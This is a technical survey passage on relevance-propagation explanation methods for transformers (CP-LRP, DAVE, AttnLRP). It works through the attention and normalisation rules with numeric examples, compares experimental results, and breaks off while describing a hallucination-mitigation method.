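Attention layers move information between tokens. Three learned matrices turn the embedding of each token into a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update token $j$, the layer multiplies its query $q_j$ by the key $k_i$ of every token $i$, which gives a score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into positive *attention weights* that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

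$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_j^{\top} k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{mj}}}, \qquad y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called *attention heads*, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

Suppose a head averages only two tokens, with scores of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and 0. The softmax gives them attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are the single numbers 4 and −2, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−2) = 2.5.

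*Layer normalisation* (LayerNorm) keeps the embeddings on a common scale. It takes the $N$ numbers in one token's embedding, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift follow, which LRP can treat as an ordinary linear layer.

### How relevance appears and disappears

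Gradient×Input double-counts relevance when attention multiplies an attention weight $p$ by a value $v$ to get $y = p\,v$. It assigns a relevance of $p \times v$ to each factor, so together they receive twice the output. An ordinary layer avoids this because its weights are fixed and receive no relevance. In attention, $p$ also depends on the input, so it receives relevance, which is passed on to the queries and keys.

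In the example, the values receive 3 and −0.5. The output increases with the first score at a rate of 0.75 × (4 − 2.5) = 1.125, and multiplying this rate by the score of 1.10 gives 1.24. The score is the product of a query and a key, so each receives the full 1.24. The values, query and key together receive 4.97, although the output is 2.5.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derived a general formula for the excess. Written for the values, queries and keys of one head, it is

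$$\sum R_{\text{in}} = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(s, v)^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The attention-weighted covariance measures how much tokens with high scores also tend to have high values. It is zero if scores and values are unrelated, which is unlikely because both come from the same embeddings. Some heads therefore receive too much relevance and others too little.

Normalisation has the opposite effect. Ignore ε and double every number in the embedding. The distances from the mean double, but so does the standard deviation, and the output stays the same. Let $f$ be the explained output as a function of the layer's input. Then $f(cx) = f(x)$ for any positive $c$, and differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives

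$$0 = \left.\frac{d}{dc} f(cx)\right|_{c=1} = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the Gradient×Input scores. The scores below the layer add up to zero, however much relevance reaches it from above. Ali and colleagues show that when ε is included, a fraction $1 - \sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \varepsilon)$ of the relevance is passed down. For a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.001, that is 0.1%.

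The remedy is to treat the standard deviation as a fixed number when computing the explanation. The layer is then linear, because it only subtracts a mean and multiplies by a constant. Gradient×Input conserves relevance in a linear layer without biases. For example, normalising an embedding with the values 5, 3 and 1 turns the 5 into 1.22. The table shows how the two calculations divide this amount, with rounded values.

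| Standard deviation | Input 5 | Input 3 | Input 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with the input | 0.51 | −0.61 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Held constant | 2.04 | −0.61 | −0.20 | 1.22 |

The zero in the first row is correct, because scaling the whole embedding changes nothing, but it is no use for dividing the output among the inputs. The second row also has a drawback, because holding the standard deviation constant leaves out an effect. Raising the lowest number brings the three closer together, and the smaller standard deviation raises the first output slightly. Leaving this out changes the sign of the last input's contribution.

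### Early attempts

One of the first uses of LRP in transformers avoided most of these difficulties by stopping at the attention heads instead of continuing to the input words. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used LRP to find which heads matter in models that translate from English. They propagated relevance from the logit of the predicted word down to the heads and summed it for each head.

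One rule for products divides relevance in proportion to the size of each factor, so a weight of 0.75 and a value of 4 would receive 16% and 84%. This conserves relevance, but the split depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If the network stored the value as 40 and divided the product by ten afterwards, the weight's share would fall to 2%, although the result would be the same.

The ranking of heads was still reasonably reliable. In each layer, a few heads had much more relevance than the others. Many of these attended mostly to a neighbouring word or to a grammatically related one, such as the object of a verb. The most relevant head in the first layer tended to pick out the rarest words in the sentence. Its largest attention weights were fairly low, so judging heads by how sharply they focus would have missed it.

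Voita and colleagues then removed heads with a separate training method that doesn't use LRP. They could remove 38 of the 48 heads in the part of an English–Russian model that processes the source sentence, and this lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Heads with recognisable functions were removed last. This supports the ranking of heads, but it can't validate relevance maps over words, because the method never produced any.

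Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, carried relevance through all the layers. They noted that matrix products break conservation, and found another problem in skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the two branches contribute 100 and −99, their sum is 1, and one unit of relevance is split into 100 and −99, which conserves the total but makes the individual scores very large.

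Their solution rescales the relevance of the two branches so that neither total is negative and the two add up to the relevance that arrived. In this example, each branch then receives about 0.50. This keeps the numbers small, but the branch that lowered the output now appears to support it. The same thing happens in the absolute-value split that Bach and colleagues gave as a cautionary example.

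The final map also uses gradients. For each block $b$, Chefer and colleagues multiply the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of the attention weights by the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights. They keep only the positive results, average over the heads, and multiply the matrices of all blocks:

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^{+}\right], \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)}$$

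The identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip connections. The row of $C$ that belongs to the classification token gives one score per patch.

They tested the method on ViT-Base with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, masking pixels in order of relevance and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. Rollout, an older method in the table, combines the attention weights of all layers and ignores the rest of the network.

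| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ rule | 41.9 | 43.5 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 |
| The same without gradients | 18.2 | 52.9 |

The z⁺ rule performs very badly. Accuracy falls almost equally fast whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first, so its ranking of pixels is almost uninformative. Its maps were also practically the same for different classes, as in convolutional networks. Chefer and colleagues' maps distinguished two animals in one photograph, and the last row suggests that the gradients contribute something beyond this distinction.

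*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) introduced a simpler version that drops relevance propagation and multiplies the gradients by the attention weights themselves. It also works for models that combine text and images. The final scores don't add up to the logit in either version, and both versions discard negative contributions, so neither can show evidence against a class.

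### Conservative propagation

Ali and colleagues returned to conservation and wrote one rule for each of the two layers that break it. In an attention head, they treat the attention weights as constants. The output is then a linear function of the values, and LRP-0 applies:

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{p_{ij}\, v_i}{\sum_m p_{mj}\, v_m}\, R(y_j)$$

In LayerNorm, they hold the standard deviation constant and again use LRP-0. With $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise,

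$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i \left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N}\right)}{\sum_m x_m \left(\delta_{mj} - \frac{1}{N}\right)}\, R(y_j)$$

The standard deviation appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. This calculation gives the second row of the table for the inputs 5, 3 and 1. Later work, including *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), calls the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

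For the attention head with weights 0.75 and 0.25, the first rule assigns relevance of 3 and −0.5 to the two values and none to the queries and keys.

| Method | Value 4 | Value −2 | Query | Keys | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 3 | −0.5 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 4.97 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

According to Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, the idea of giving all the relevance of a product to one factor comes from earlier LRP work on recurrent networks. These networks contain gates that let a signal through or block it, and the "signal-take-all" rule assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. CP-LRP treats attention weights as gates, so they receive no relevance.

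Both rules can be implemented without special code by stopping the gradient at the attention weights and at the standard deviation, then running ordinary Gradient×Input. This works because LRP-0 and Gradient×Input agree in linear layers. Deep learning libraries have a command for stopping the gradient, usually named "detach", which keeps a number in the calculation but sets its derivative to zero. On a set of film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for unmodified Gradient×Input, because the software can skip part of the gradient calculation.

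This shortcut originally departed from LRP in the fully connected layers that follow attention, where many transformers use the GELU activation function instead of the ReLU. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by a factor $\Phi(z)$ that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Gradient×Input also counts the change in this factor, so at $z = 1$ it gives 1.08, while GELU outputs 0.84. LRP normally passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, but Arras and colleagues point out that early implementations of CP-LRP, including that of Ali and colleagues, did not.

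### What the experiments support

Ali and colleagues first checked conservation in two trained transformers, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits. With both rules in place, the sum of the relevance scores followed the model's output closely. They attribute the small deviations to biases. The sums from Gradient×Input did not follow the output, and for the digits they tended to fall as it rose.

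Two perturbation tests on nine datasets compared the rankings. The activation test starts with a sentence of placeholder tokens and restores the original tokens, most relevant first. It measures the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. The pruning test removes the tokens with the smallest absolute relevance first and measures the squared change in the logits. For molecules, the tests add or remove atoms instead of tokens.

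| Method | Film reviews, activation (higher is better) | Emotions in tweets, activation | Molecules, activation | Film reviews, pruning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.624 | 3.97 |
| Chefer and colleagues, simpler version | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 2.26 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 | 2.10 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 | 2.02 |
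| LayerNorm rule only | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 1.78 |
| Both rules (CP-LRP) | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 | 1.56 |

CP-LRP had the best score on all nine datasets in both tests, but most of the improvement comes from the LayerNorm rule. In the activation test on film reviews, the LayerNorm rule raises the score from 0.847 to 0.907, and the attention rule adds only 0.001. On molecules, the attention rule alone does no better than Gradient×Input. The attention rule helps more in the pruning test, where it lowers the error from 1.78 to 1.56. The evidence is therefore convincing for holding the standard deviation constant, but weaker for holding attention constant.

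Ali and colleagues also used CP-LRP to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model that others had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They applied it to the difference between the positive and negative logits and collected the relevance of every personal name. Male and female names had similar relevance distributions. Common Western male names such as "Lee" and "Barry" stood out among those that contributed most to a positive classification, while "Chan", "Castro" and "Saddam Hussein" contributed to a negative one.

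They present it as an advantage that this analysis needs no artificial sentences. If the relevance scores are right, it does separate a name's effect from that of the surrounding words. They did not report swapping the names in the same reviews, which would have checked this directly.

### What a fixed attention pattern leaves out

A CP-LRP map shows which values entered the output and with what weight, but not what determined those weights. Suppose the query in the two-token example comes from a third token. Setting this query to zero makes both scores zero, so the attention weights become equal and the output falls from 2.5 to 1. Reversing the query's sign instead swaps the weights, and the output becomes −0.5. CP-LRP still assigns the query zero relevance, so this part of the map is unfaithful by the leave-one-out standard.

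In a full transformer, the third token may still receive relevance, because its embedding also supplies a value and continues through the skip connection. The omission is most serious for tokens that influence the output mainly by directing attention to other tokens. For example, words in a question could determine which sentence of a document a question-answering model uses, but a CP-LRP map might highlight that sentence and leave the question almost blank.

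*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which rewrites several propagation rules as a game between two players, accurately describes conservative propagation as explaining the network "conditioned on its realized attention pattern". Its game-based method also holds attention fixed. In the paper's tests on ViT-B/16, a version of ViT-Base with 16 × 16 patches, sending full gradients through the attention block instead lowered the localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624.

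This is a limited practical reason to accept the omission. A map can score well on localisation by staying on the object, even if the model relied on something else. The comparison was also with ordinary gradients, which produce the excess relevance that the formula for attention heads predicts. A different rule for queries and keys, such as the one in AttnLRP, could still do better.

### DAVE

DAVE, short for Distribution-aware Attribution via ViT Gradient Decomposition, reaches nearly the same rules from a different starting point. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) write every layer of a vision transformer as a linear map $L(X)$ that depends on the input $X$, plus a bias $B$. The derivative then has two parts:

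$$F(X) = L(X)\,X + B, \qquad D F = L(X) + \big(D L(X)\big)\,X$$

$L(X)$ describes what the layer does to this input, and the other term describes how $L(X)$ would change if the input changed. In attention, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights and the matrices that produce the values. In LayerNorm it contains the division by the standard deviation, and in GELU the factor $\Phi(z)$. DAVE keeps $L(X)$ and drops the other term. CP-LRP does the same by stopping the gradients, but DAVE also holds the GELU factor constant, which closes the gap that Arras and colleagues describe.

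Multiplying the combined map of all layers by the input gives a score for every pixel, but the result shows a visible grid. The network cuts every image into patches at the same places and applies the same weights to each patch, which leaves a pattern that has little to do with the content. DAVE removes it by averaging over altered copies of the image:

$$\mathrm{DAVE}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau, \epsilon}\!\left[\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau(X + \epsilon))\big)\right] \odot X$$

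Here $W$ is the combined map, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a random change: a rotation of up to 20°, a shift of up to a tenth of the image, and a mirror flip half the time. After computing $W$ for the altered image, the method reverses the change. The object's features return to their original position, while the grid ends up somewhere different each time and averages out. Wróbel and colleagues use 50 copies, so each explanation requires 50 forward and backward passes. Because $W$ comes from the altered images, the scores no longer add up to the logit of the original image.

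The main test places four images of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and measures the percentage of positive relevance in the cell of the chosen class, which would be 25% if the relevance were spread evenly.

| Model | Gradient×Input | Best competing method | DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 32.7 | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| DeiT-B | 30.3 | 55.5 | 63.5 |
| DeiT-III-B | 30.0 | 53.8 | 65.8 |
| DINO-B | 33.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

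The margin is large on the two DeiT models and small on the others. In a second test, of how much relevance falls inside a box around the object, DAVE led by 0.5 to 2.6 points on three models. On ViT-B it scored 78.6%, below the 80.8% of the original method by Chefer and colleagues.

It is harder to tell which part of DAVE is responsible for its gains, because the comparison doesn't include CP-LRP and the paper shows the effect of each step only in pictures. Results on B-cos networks offer some evidence. The built-in explanation of these networks already uses an input-dependent linear map, so any gain over it probably comes from averaging. DAVE raised the grid score from 79.7% to 84.0% in a B-cos transformer, but only from 87.7% to 88.4% in a version that begins with convolutional layers. This fits the idea that averaging mainly removes the pattern of the patches.

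There is less evidence on faithfulness. Wróbel and colleagues removed pixels starting with the least relevant and found that the class probability fell more slowly with DAVE than with the other methods. They did not test removing the most relevant pixels first, which would show whether the model depends most on the pixels ranked highest. Averaging doesn't restore the influence of queries and keys, because each of the 50 passes holds the attention weights fixed. A token that affects the output only through its query would still receive no relevance.

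## What changes when relevance also passes through the softmax?

Holding attention fixed leaves queries and keys without relevance, even where they determine which value reaches the output. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives the attention weights a share of the relevance and passes it through the softmax to the queries and keys. This method scored better than CP-LRP in the paper's tests, most clearly on language models, but some relevance disappears in every softmax.

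### One expansion for all layers

Achtibat and colleagues start from a first-order expansion of each operation in the network. If $J_{ji}$ is the derivative of output $j$ with respect to input $i$, then

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\, x_i + \tilde{b}_j$$

The term $\tilde{b}_j$ is a bias in a wide sense. It contains everything that the linear terms miss, including the approximation error. Each input receives relevance in proportion to its own term:

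$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{J_{ji}\, x_i}{f_j(x)}\, R_j$$

The bias keeps the remaining fraction, $\tilde{b}_j / f_j(x)$. In a linear layer the derivatives are the weights, so adding the usual stabiliser to the denominator gives LRP-ε.

Achtibat and colleagues count the bias's share of the relevance as preserved, because Bach and colleagues had treated a bias as one more neuron. But that share never reaches a token, so the token scores no longer add up to the logit. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of language model errors, uses AttnLRP for its faithfulness despite the looser conservation.

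Activation functions such as GELU are easy to handle because they have one input and one output. The *identity rule* assigns all of the output's relevance to the input, so relevance is conserved exactly.

### Splitting a product in half

An attention head computes $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} v_i$, where both the weights $p$ and the values $v$ depend on the input. The first of AttnLRP's two steps divides the output's relevance among the products $p_{ij} v_i$ in proportion to their size, which conserves the total. In the running example, with attention weights 0.75 and 0.25, values 4 and −2, and an output of 2.5, the two products receive 3 and −0.5.

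The second step divides each product between its factors. For $f = p\,v$, the derivative with respect to $p$ is $v$, so the linear term for $p$ is $p\,v$. The term for $v$ is the same. Together they come to twice the output, which is the double counting that Gradient×Input suffers from, and the bias has to be $-p\,v$ to compensate. Spreading this bias evenly over the two factors leaves each with half:

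$$R(p_{ij}) = \sum_d \frac{p_{ij}\, v_{id}}{2\, y_{jd}}\, R(y_{jd}), \qquad R(v_{id}) = \sum_j \frac{p_{ij}\, v_{id}}{2\, y_{jd}}\, R(y_{jd})$$

Here $d$ runs over the entries of a value vector. Relevance is conserved exactly, apart from the effect of the stabiliser. In the example, the values receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.25, and so do the attention weights. Unlike the older rule, which split a product's relevance by the size of its factors, this one doesn't depend on the units in which the network stores a value.

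Shapley values also lead to an equal split if zero stands for an absent factor. Neither factor produces anything without the other, so both get equal credit. But zero is a questionable baseline for an attention weight, because a softmax without any information about two tokens gives each a weight of 0.5. With 0.5 as the baseline for the weight and 0 for the value, the Shapley values for the product 0.75 × 4 are 0.5 for the weight and 2.5 for the value, instead of 1.5 each.

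The equal split also violates implementation invariance, because multiplying an activation by a gate that always equals 1 leaves the function unchanged but halves the activation's relevance.

### The softmax rule

For one query, let $s_i$ be the attention scores and $p_i$ the weights that the softmax computes from them. Raising a score raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_i} = p_j\,(\delta_{ij} - p_i)$$

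Putting this into the general formula, the factor $p_j$ cancels against the denominator, and score $i$ receives $(\delta_{ij} - p_i)\, s_i\, R(p_j)$ from weight $j$. Adding up over all the weights gives

$$R(s_i) = s_i \Big( R(p_i) - p_i \sum_j R(p_j) \Big)$$

The weights in the example have relevance 1.5 and −0.25, for a total of 1.25. The first score is ln 3, about 1.10, so it receives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.25), or 0.62. The second score is 0, so it receives nothing. The remaining 0.63 goes to the bias.

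Each attention score is a product of a query and a key, so the equal split applies again and gives 0.31 each to the query and the keys. The head passes on 1.87 of its 2.5 units of relevance in total. The query now has positive relevance, which is correct because setting the query to zero would lower the output from 2.5 to 1.

Achtibat and colleagues defend the bias term by noting that a softmax over $N$ scores outputs $1/N$ when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output is a constant. The example supports this reasonably well, since the bias terms of the two weights are 0.54 and 0.46, close to the 0.5 that the softmax outputs for two zeros.

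They also show that forcing exact conservation can produce extremely large relevance values. One way to force it is to divide the bias's share equally among the inputs. The second score would then receive relevance of about 0.32, although its value is zero. If that zero comes from a query and key whose contributions are 1 and −1, the next step divides by zero plus a tiny stabiliser, and the relevance grows to hundreds of thousands. Passing relevance through the softmax with the identity rule causes the same problem. In LLaMa 2-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters, both variants produced relevance scores of up to 10¹⁵, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

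A third option is to leave out the bias and divide by the linear part alone, but this can reverse signs. For example, the second attention weight is 0.25, while its linear part is −0.21.

### Where is zero for an attention score?

A softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged. It does change the relevance. The figures below come from applying Achtibat and colleagues' formula to the example; their paper has no such worked case.

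| Attention scores | Attention weights | Relevance of the scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.62, 0 | 0.62 |
| 2.10, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.18, −0.56 | 0.62 |
| 0, −1.10 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0.62 | 0.62 |

The sum stays the same because the two bracketed terms in the rule, 0.56 and −0.56, cancel. But the division between the tokens is arbitrary. In the last row, all the relevance has moved from the first token's score to the second's.

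The paper describes the rule as an expansion at the actual input, where the rule takes the derivative. But the rule then multiplies that derivative by the full score, which is the score's difference from zero, so zero is the implicit baseline. An attention score of zero has no special meaning, unlike a ReLU activation of zero.

The shift's effect on the relevance map depends on where the shift comes from. If the layer that computes the keys adds the same bias to each of them, that bias term absorbs the extra relevance and the tokens' scores don't change. If the shift comes from something all the token embeddings have in common, the extra relevance reaches the tokens. The second token would then receive −0.28 through its key instead of 0, even though the shift has no influence on the attention pattern.

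Another weakness is that the scores receive little relevance when a head attends almost entirely to one token. Suppose the first score rises to 4.60, so that the weights become 0.99 and 0.01 and the output 3.94. The attention weights then hold 1.97 units of relevance, but only 0.14 units reach the scores, because a first-order expansion depends on the slope of the softmax, which is nearly flat at this point. Yet setting the query to zero would lower the output from 3.94 to 1, a larger effect than with the original score.

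Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge the problem of vanishing slopes but argue that it does little harm inside attention, because the values still carry their half of the relevance. At a classifier's final softmax, relevance could stop altogether, so they explain the logits instead. To explain a probability, they suggest first flattening the softmax by dividing its inputs by a larger constant.

### Normalisation

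For LayerNorm, AttnLRP gives the same result as CP-LRP. It treats the subtraction of the mean as a linear layer and applies the identity rule to the division by the standard deviation. The identity rule also covers LLaMa 2's RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting a mean. Under this rule, the division conserves relevance exactly.

Ali and colleagues simply treated the standard deviation as a constant, whereas Achtibat and colleagues derive the rule from an expansion around zero. There, the derivative of each output with respect to every input except the corresponding one is zero, so only one input contributes to each output, which gives the identity rule.

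The derivation is formally correct but lends the rule little support, because zero is a poor place to approximate this function. With the common setting of ε = 10⁻⁶ inside the square root, the slope at zero is 1,000. For an embedding with variance 1, an input of 1 then has a linear term of 1,000 and a bias of about −999, which add up to an output of 1. The identity rule follows only because the single input receives both the linear term and the bias. Evidence that the rule is faithful therefore has to come from experiments, and those of Ali and colleagues showed this fairly well.

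### A gradient with three changes

AttnLRP needs no separate machinery for passing relevance back. Write the relevance of each number in the network as its value times a coefficient, as for LRP-0 in ReLU networks. The coefficients then follow the chain rule, except in three places:

- At an activation function, the derivative gives way to the ratio of output to input. For GELU this ratio is $\Phi(z)$.
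- At a normalisation layer, the standard deviation counts as a constant.
- At a product of two computed quantities, each factor receives half its usual gradient.

The softmax needs no change at all. The rule derived above is its ordinary gradient multiplied by the input.

Within a single attention head, AttnLRP therefore gives the values half of what Gradient×Input would give them, and the queries and keys a quarter. CP-LRP gives the values the full amount and the queries and keys nothing. These multipliers are the same for every head and every input, so AttnLRP doesn't estimate how much of a particular head's output is due to its attention pattern. They also multiply over depth, so a path through the values of three successive attention layers gets an eighth of the relevance that CP-LRP would assign it.

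LXT, the software library that accompanies the paper, implements the method in this way and credits Arras and colleagues with the formulation. According to LXT's *Quickstart*, this formulation gives the same results as the original implementation but runs more efficiently. The library replaces parts of a model's code so that an ordinary backward pass produces the modified gradient. It supports LLaMa, Gemma 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, among others. For Qwen 3, the relevance is skewed toward the first token, according to LXT.

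With *checkpointing*, an explanation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the text is. Checkpointing discards most activations and recomputes them during the backward pass, so memory grows with the square root of the number of layers. Methods that perturb one token at a time need one forward pass per token, or 4,096 passes for a text of 4,096 tokens.

Perturbation needs less memory than AttnLRP. On a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics cards, it could explain the 70-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 at its full context length of 4,096 tokens, while AttnLRP ran out of memory on shorter texts.

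### Why vision transformers need LRP-γ

Achtibat and colleagues use LRP-ε in every linear layer of language models and obtain clean relevance maps. The same setting gives noisy maps in vision transformers, and they attribute the noise to gradient shattering. They suspect that language models avoid this problem because text is discrete, but they did not test this.

Their remedy is LRP-γ in the linear layers outside attention. The standard formula doesn't allow for negative activations, which transformers have, so they use a general version that looks at the sign of a neuron's total. With $z_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$ and $z_j$ for the total,

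$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^+}\, R_j & \text{if } z_j > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^-}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^-}\, R_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule strengthens contributions that have the same sign as the total, which damps the large opposing terms that cause the noise. The best combination in the search used γ = 0.25 in the convolution that embeds the patches, γ = 0.05 in the other linear layers, and LRP-ε in the layers that produce the queries, keys and values or combine the heads' outputs.

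The next table gives the area between perturbation curves on ViT-B/16, where higher is better.

| Attention rules | LRP-ε in all linear layers | LRP-γ outside attention |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP | 2.79 | 6.19 |

Switching to LRP-γ more than doubles the score under either set of attention rules, while passing relevance through the softmax adds at most 0.26. For images, the choice of rule in the ordinary linear layers matters far more than the treatment of attention. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed is important. A z⁺ version of the softmax rule improved their scores, but it takes longer to compute.

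They chose γ using the same kind of perturbation test that they report, which makes the scores in the right-hand column somewhat optimistic. They ran the same search for CP-LRP, so the comparison between the rows is fair. They also warn that other models may need other values of γ.

### The experiments of 2024

The main perturbation tests covered 3,200 ImageNet photographs, 4,000 film reviews and 4,000 Wikipedia articles. For the film reviews, the researchers added a final layer to LLaMa 2-7b and trained only that layer to classify reviews as positive or negative, reaching 93% accuracy. For the Wikipedia articles, they explained the model's prediction of the next word. They removed pixels or whole token embeddings by setting them to zero and measured the area between perturbation curves in logits.

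They also used SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about short passages, with two further models, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL. Here the score is the share of correctly answered questions for which the most relevant token lies where the answer appears in the passage.

Among the competing methods, integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. AtMan suppresses the attention to one token at a time. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from thousands of altered inputs, which took too much computation for the language models.

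| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2, film reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Chefer and colleagues, simpler version | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
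| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – | – | – |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP has the best score in every column, with one tie. On LLaMa 2, the margins are many times the standard errors, which are 0.05 for the reviews and 0.13 for Wikipedia. AttnLRP also scored best on two larger vision transformers, again with a small lead over CP-LRP with LRP-γ.

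The question-answering results are weaker evidence. Like localisation tests on images, they rest on the assumption that the model relied only on the marked area, which Achtibat and colleagues concede isn't entirely accurate. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. When they compared all the positive relevance with the answer's location, AtMan had the better overlap on Mixtral, 0.83 against 0.72.

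AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP ranges from 3 percentage points on Flan-T5 to 46 on Mixtral. The models differ in how many products of computed quantities they contain. Flan-T5 has them only in attention. LLaMa 2 also has *gated* layers, which multiply one transformed copy of an embedding by another. Mixtral adds a *router*, which sends each token to a few of several sub-networks and weights their outputs with a softmax.

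Ali and colleagues had not covered gates and routers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by treating the gate or routing weight as a constant. They then replaced CP-LRP's rules with their own, one type of layer at a time.

| Layers with AttnLRP rules | LLaMa 2, film reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
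| Attention and gated layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Attention, gated layers and router | – | – | 0.96 |

Only about half of the improvement on LLaMa 2 comes from attention. The rest comes from the equal split in the gated layers, which have no softmax. The attention row also combines two changes, because AttnLRP passes relevance to the queries and keys and halves what the values receive. The table supports the whole set of rules on these models, but it doesn't show how much the softmax rule contributes by itself.

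### Relevance of hidden neurons

AttnLRP assigns relevance to hidden neurons as well as tokens. These include neurons in the layers that produce queries and keys, which receive no relevance under CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues used the neuron scores to look for neurons that contributed to particular predictions of Phi-1.5, a small language model.

"AttnLRP: Attention-Aware Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers" examines the neurons just before the second linear layer of each feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. When such a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the token's embedding. Comparing this vector with the model's vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. The paper also collects the Wikipedia sentences that activate a neuron most and applies AttnLRP to the neuron's activation to identify which words trigger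 it.

The model predicted "Arctic" for a prompt about where ice bears live. One of the most relevant neurons, in layer 17, responded to sentences about low temperatures and promoted words such as "freezing" and "skiing". The researchers switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another, found through a prompt about children and sugar. The model then placed the bears in a candy store. Amplifying a third neuron, which responded to dryness, changed the answer to "desert".

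Like leave-one-out, these interventions test the model directly. They show that the neurons can influence the answer in the expected direction. They are weaker evidence for the relevance ranking, because the examples are few and strongly amplifying a neuron that promotes certain words would probably have an effect no matter how the neuron was found. A stricter test would switch off neurons in order of relevance and compare the results with those from other ranking methods.

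### Steering multimodal models away from hallucinations

A 2026 method uses AttnLRP to change a model's answers while it writes them. Multimodal language models, which accept images or sound along with text, sometimes describe things that aren't there. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, trace this to models relying too much on the text and too little on the image. They call their remedy LIME, for Learning Inference-time Modality Enhancement. (It has nothing to do with an older explanation method of the same name.)

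Each time the model is about to produce a word, LIME computes the relevance $R_i$ of every input token for that word's logit. It then adjusts the keys and values in all layers to lower the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{i \in P} \ln \frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/\tau}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

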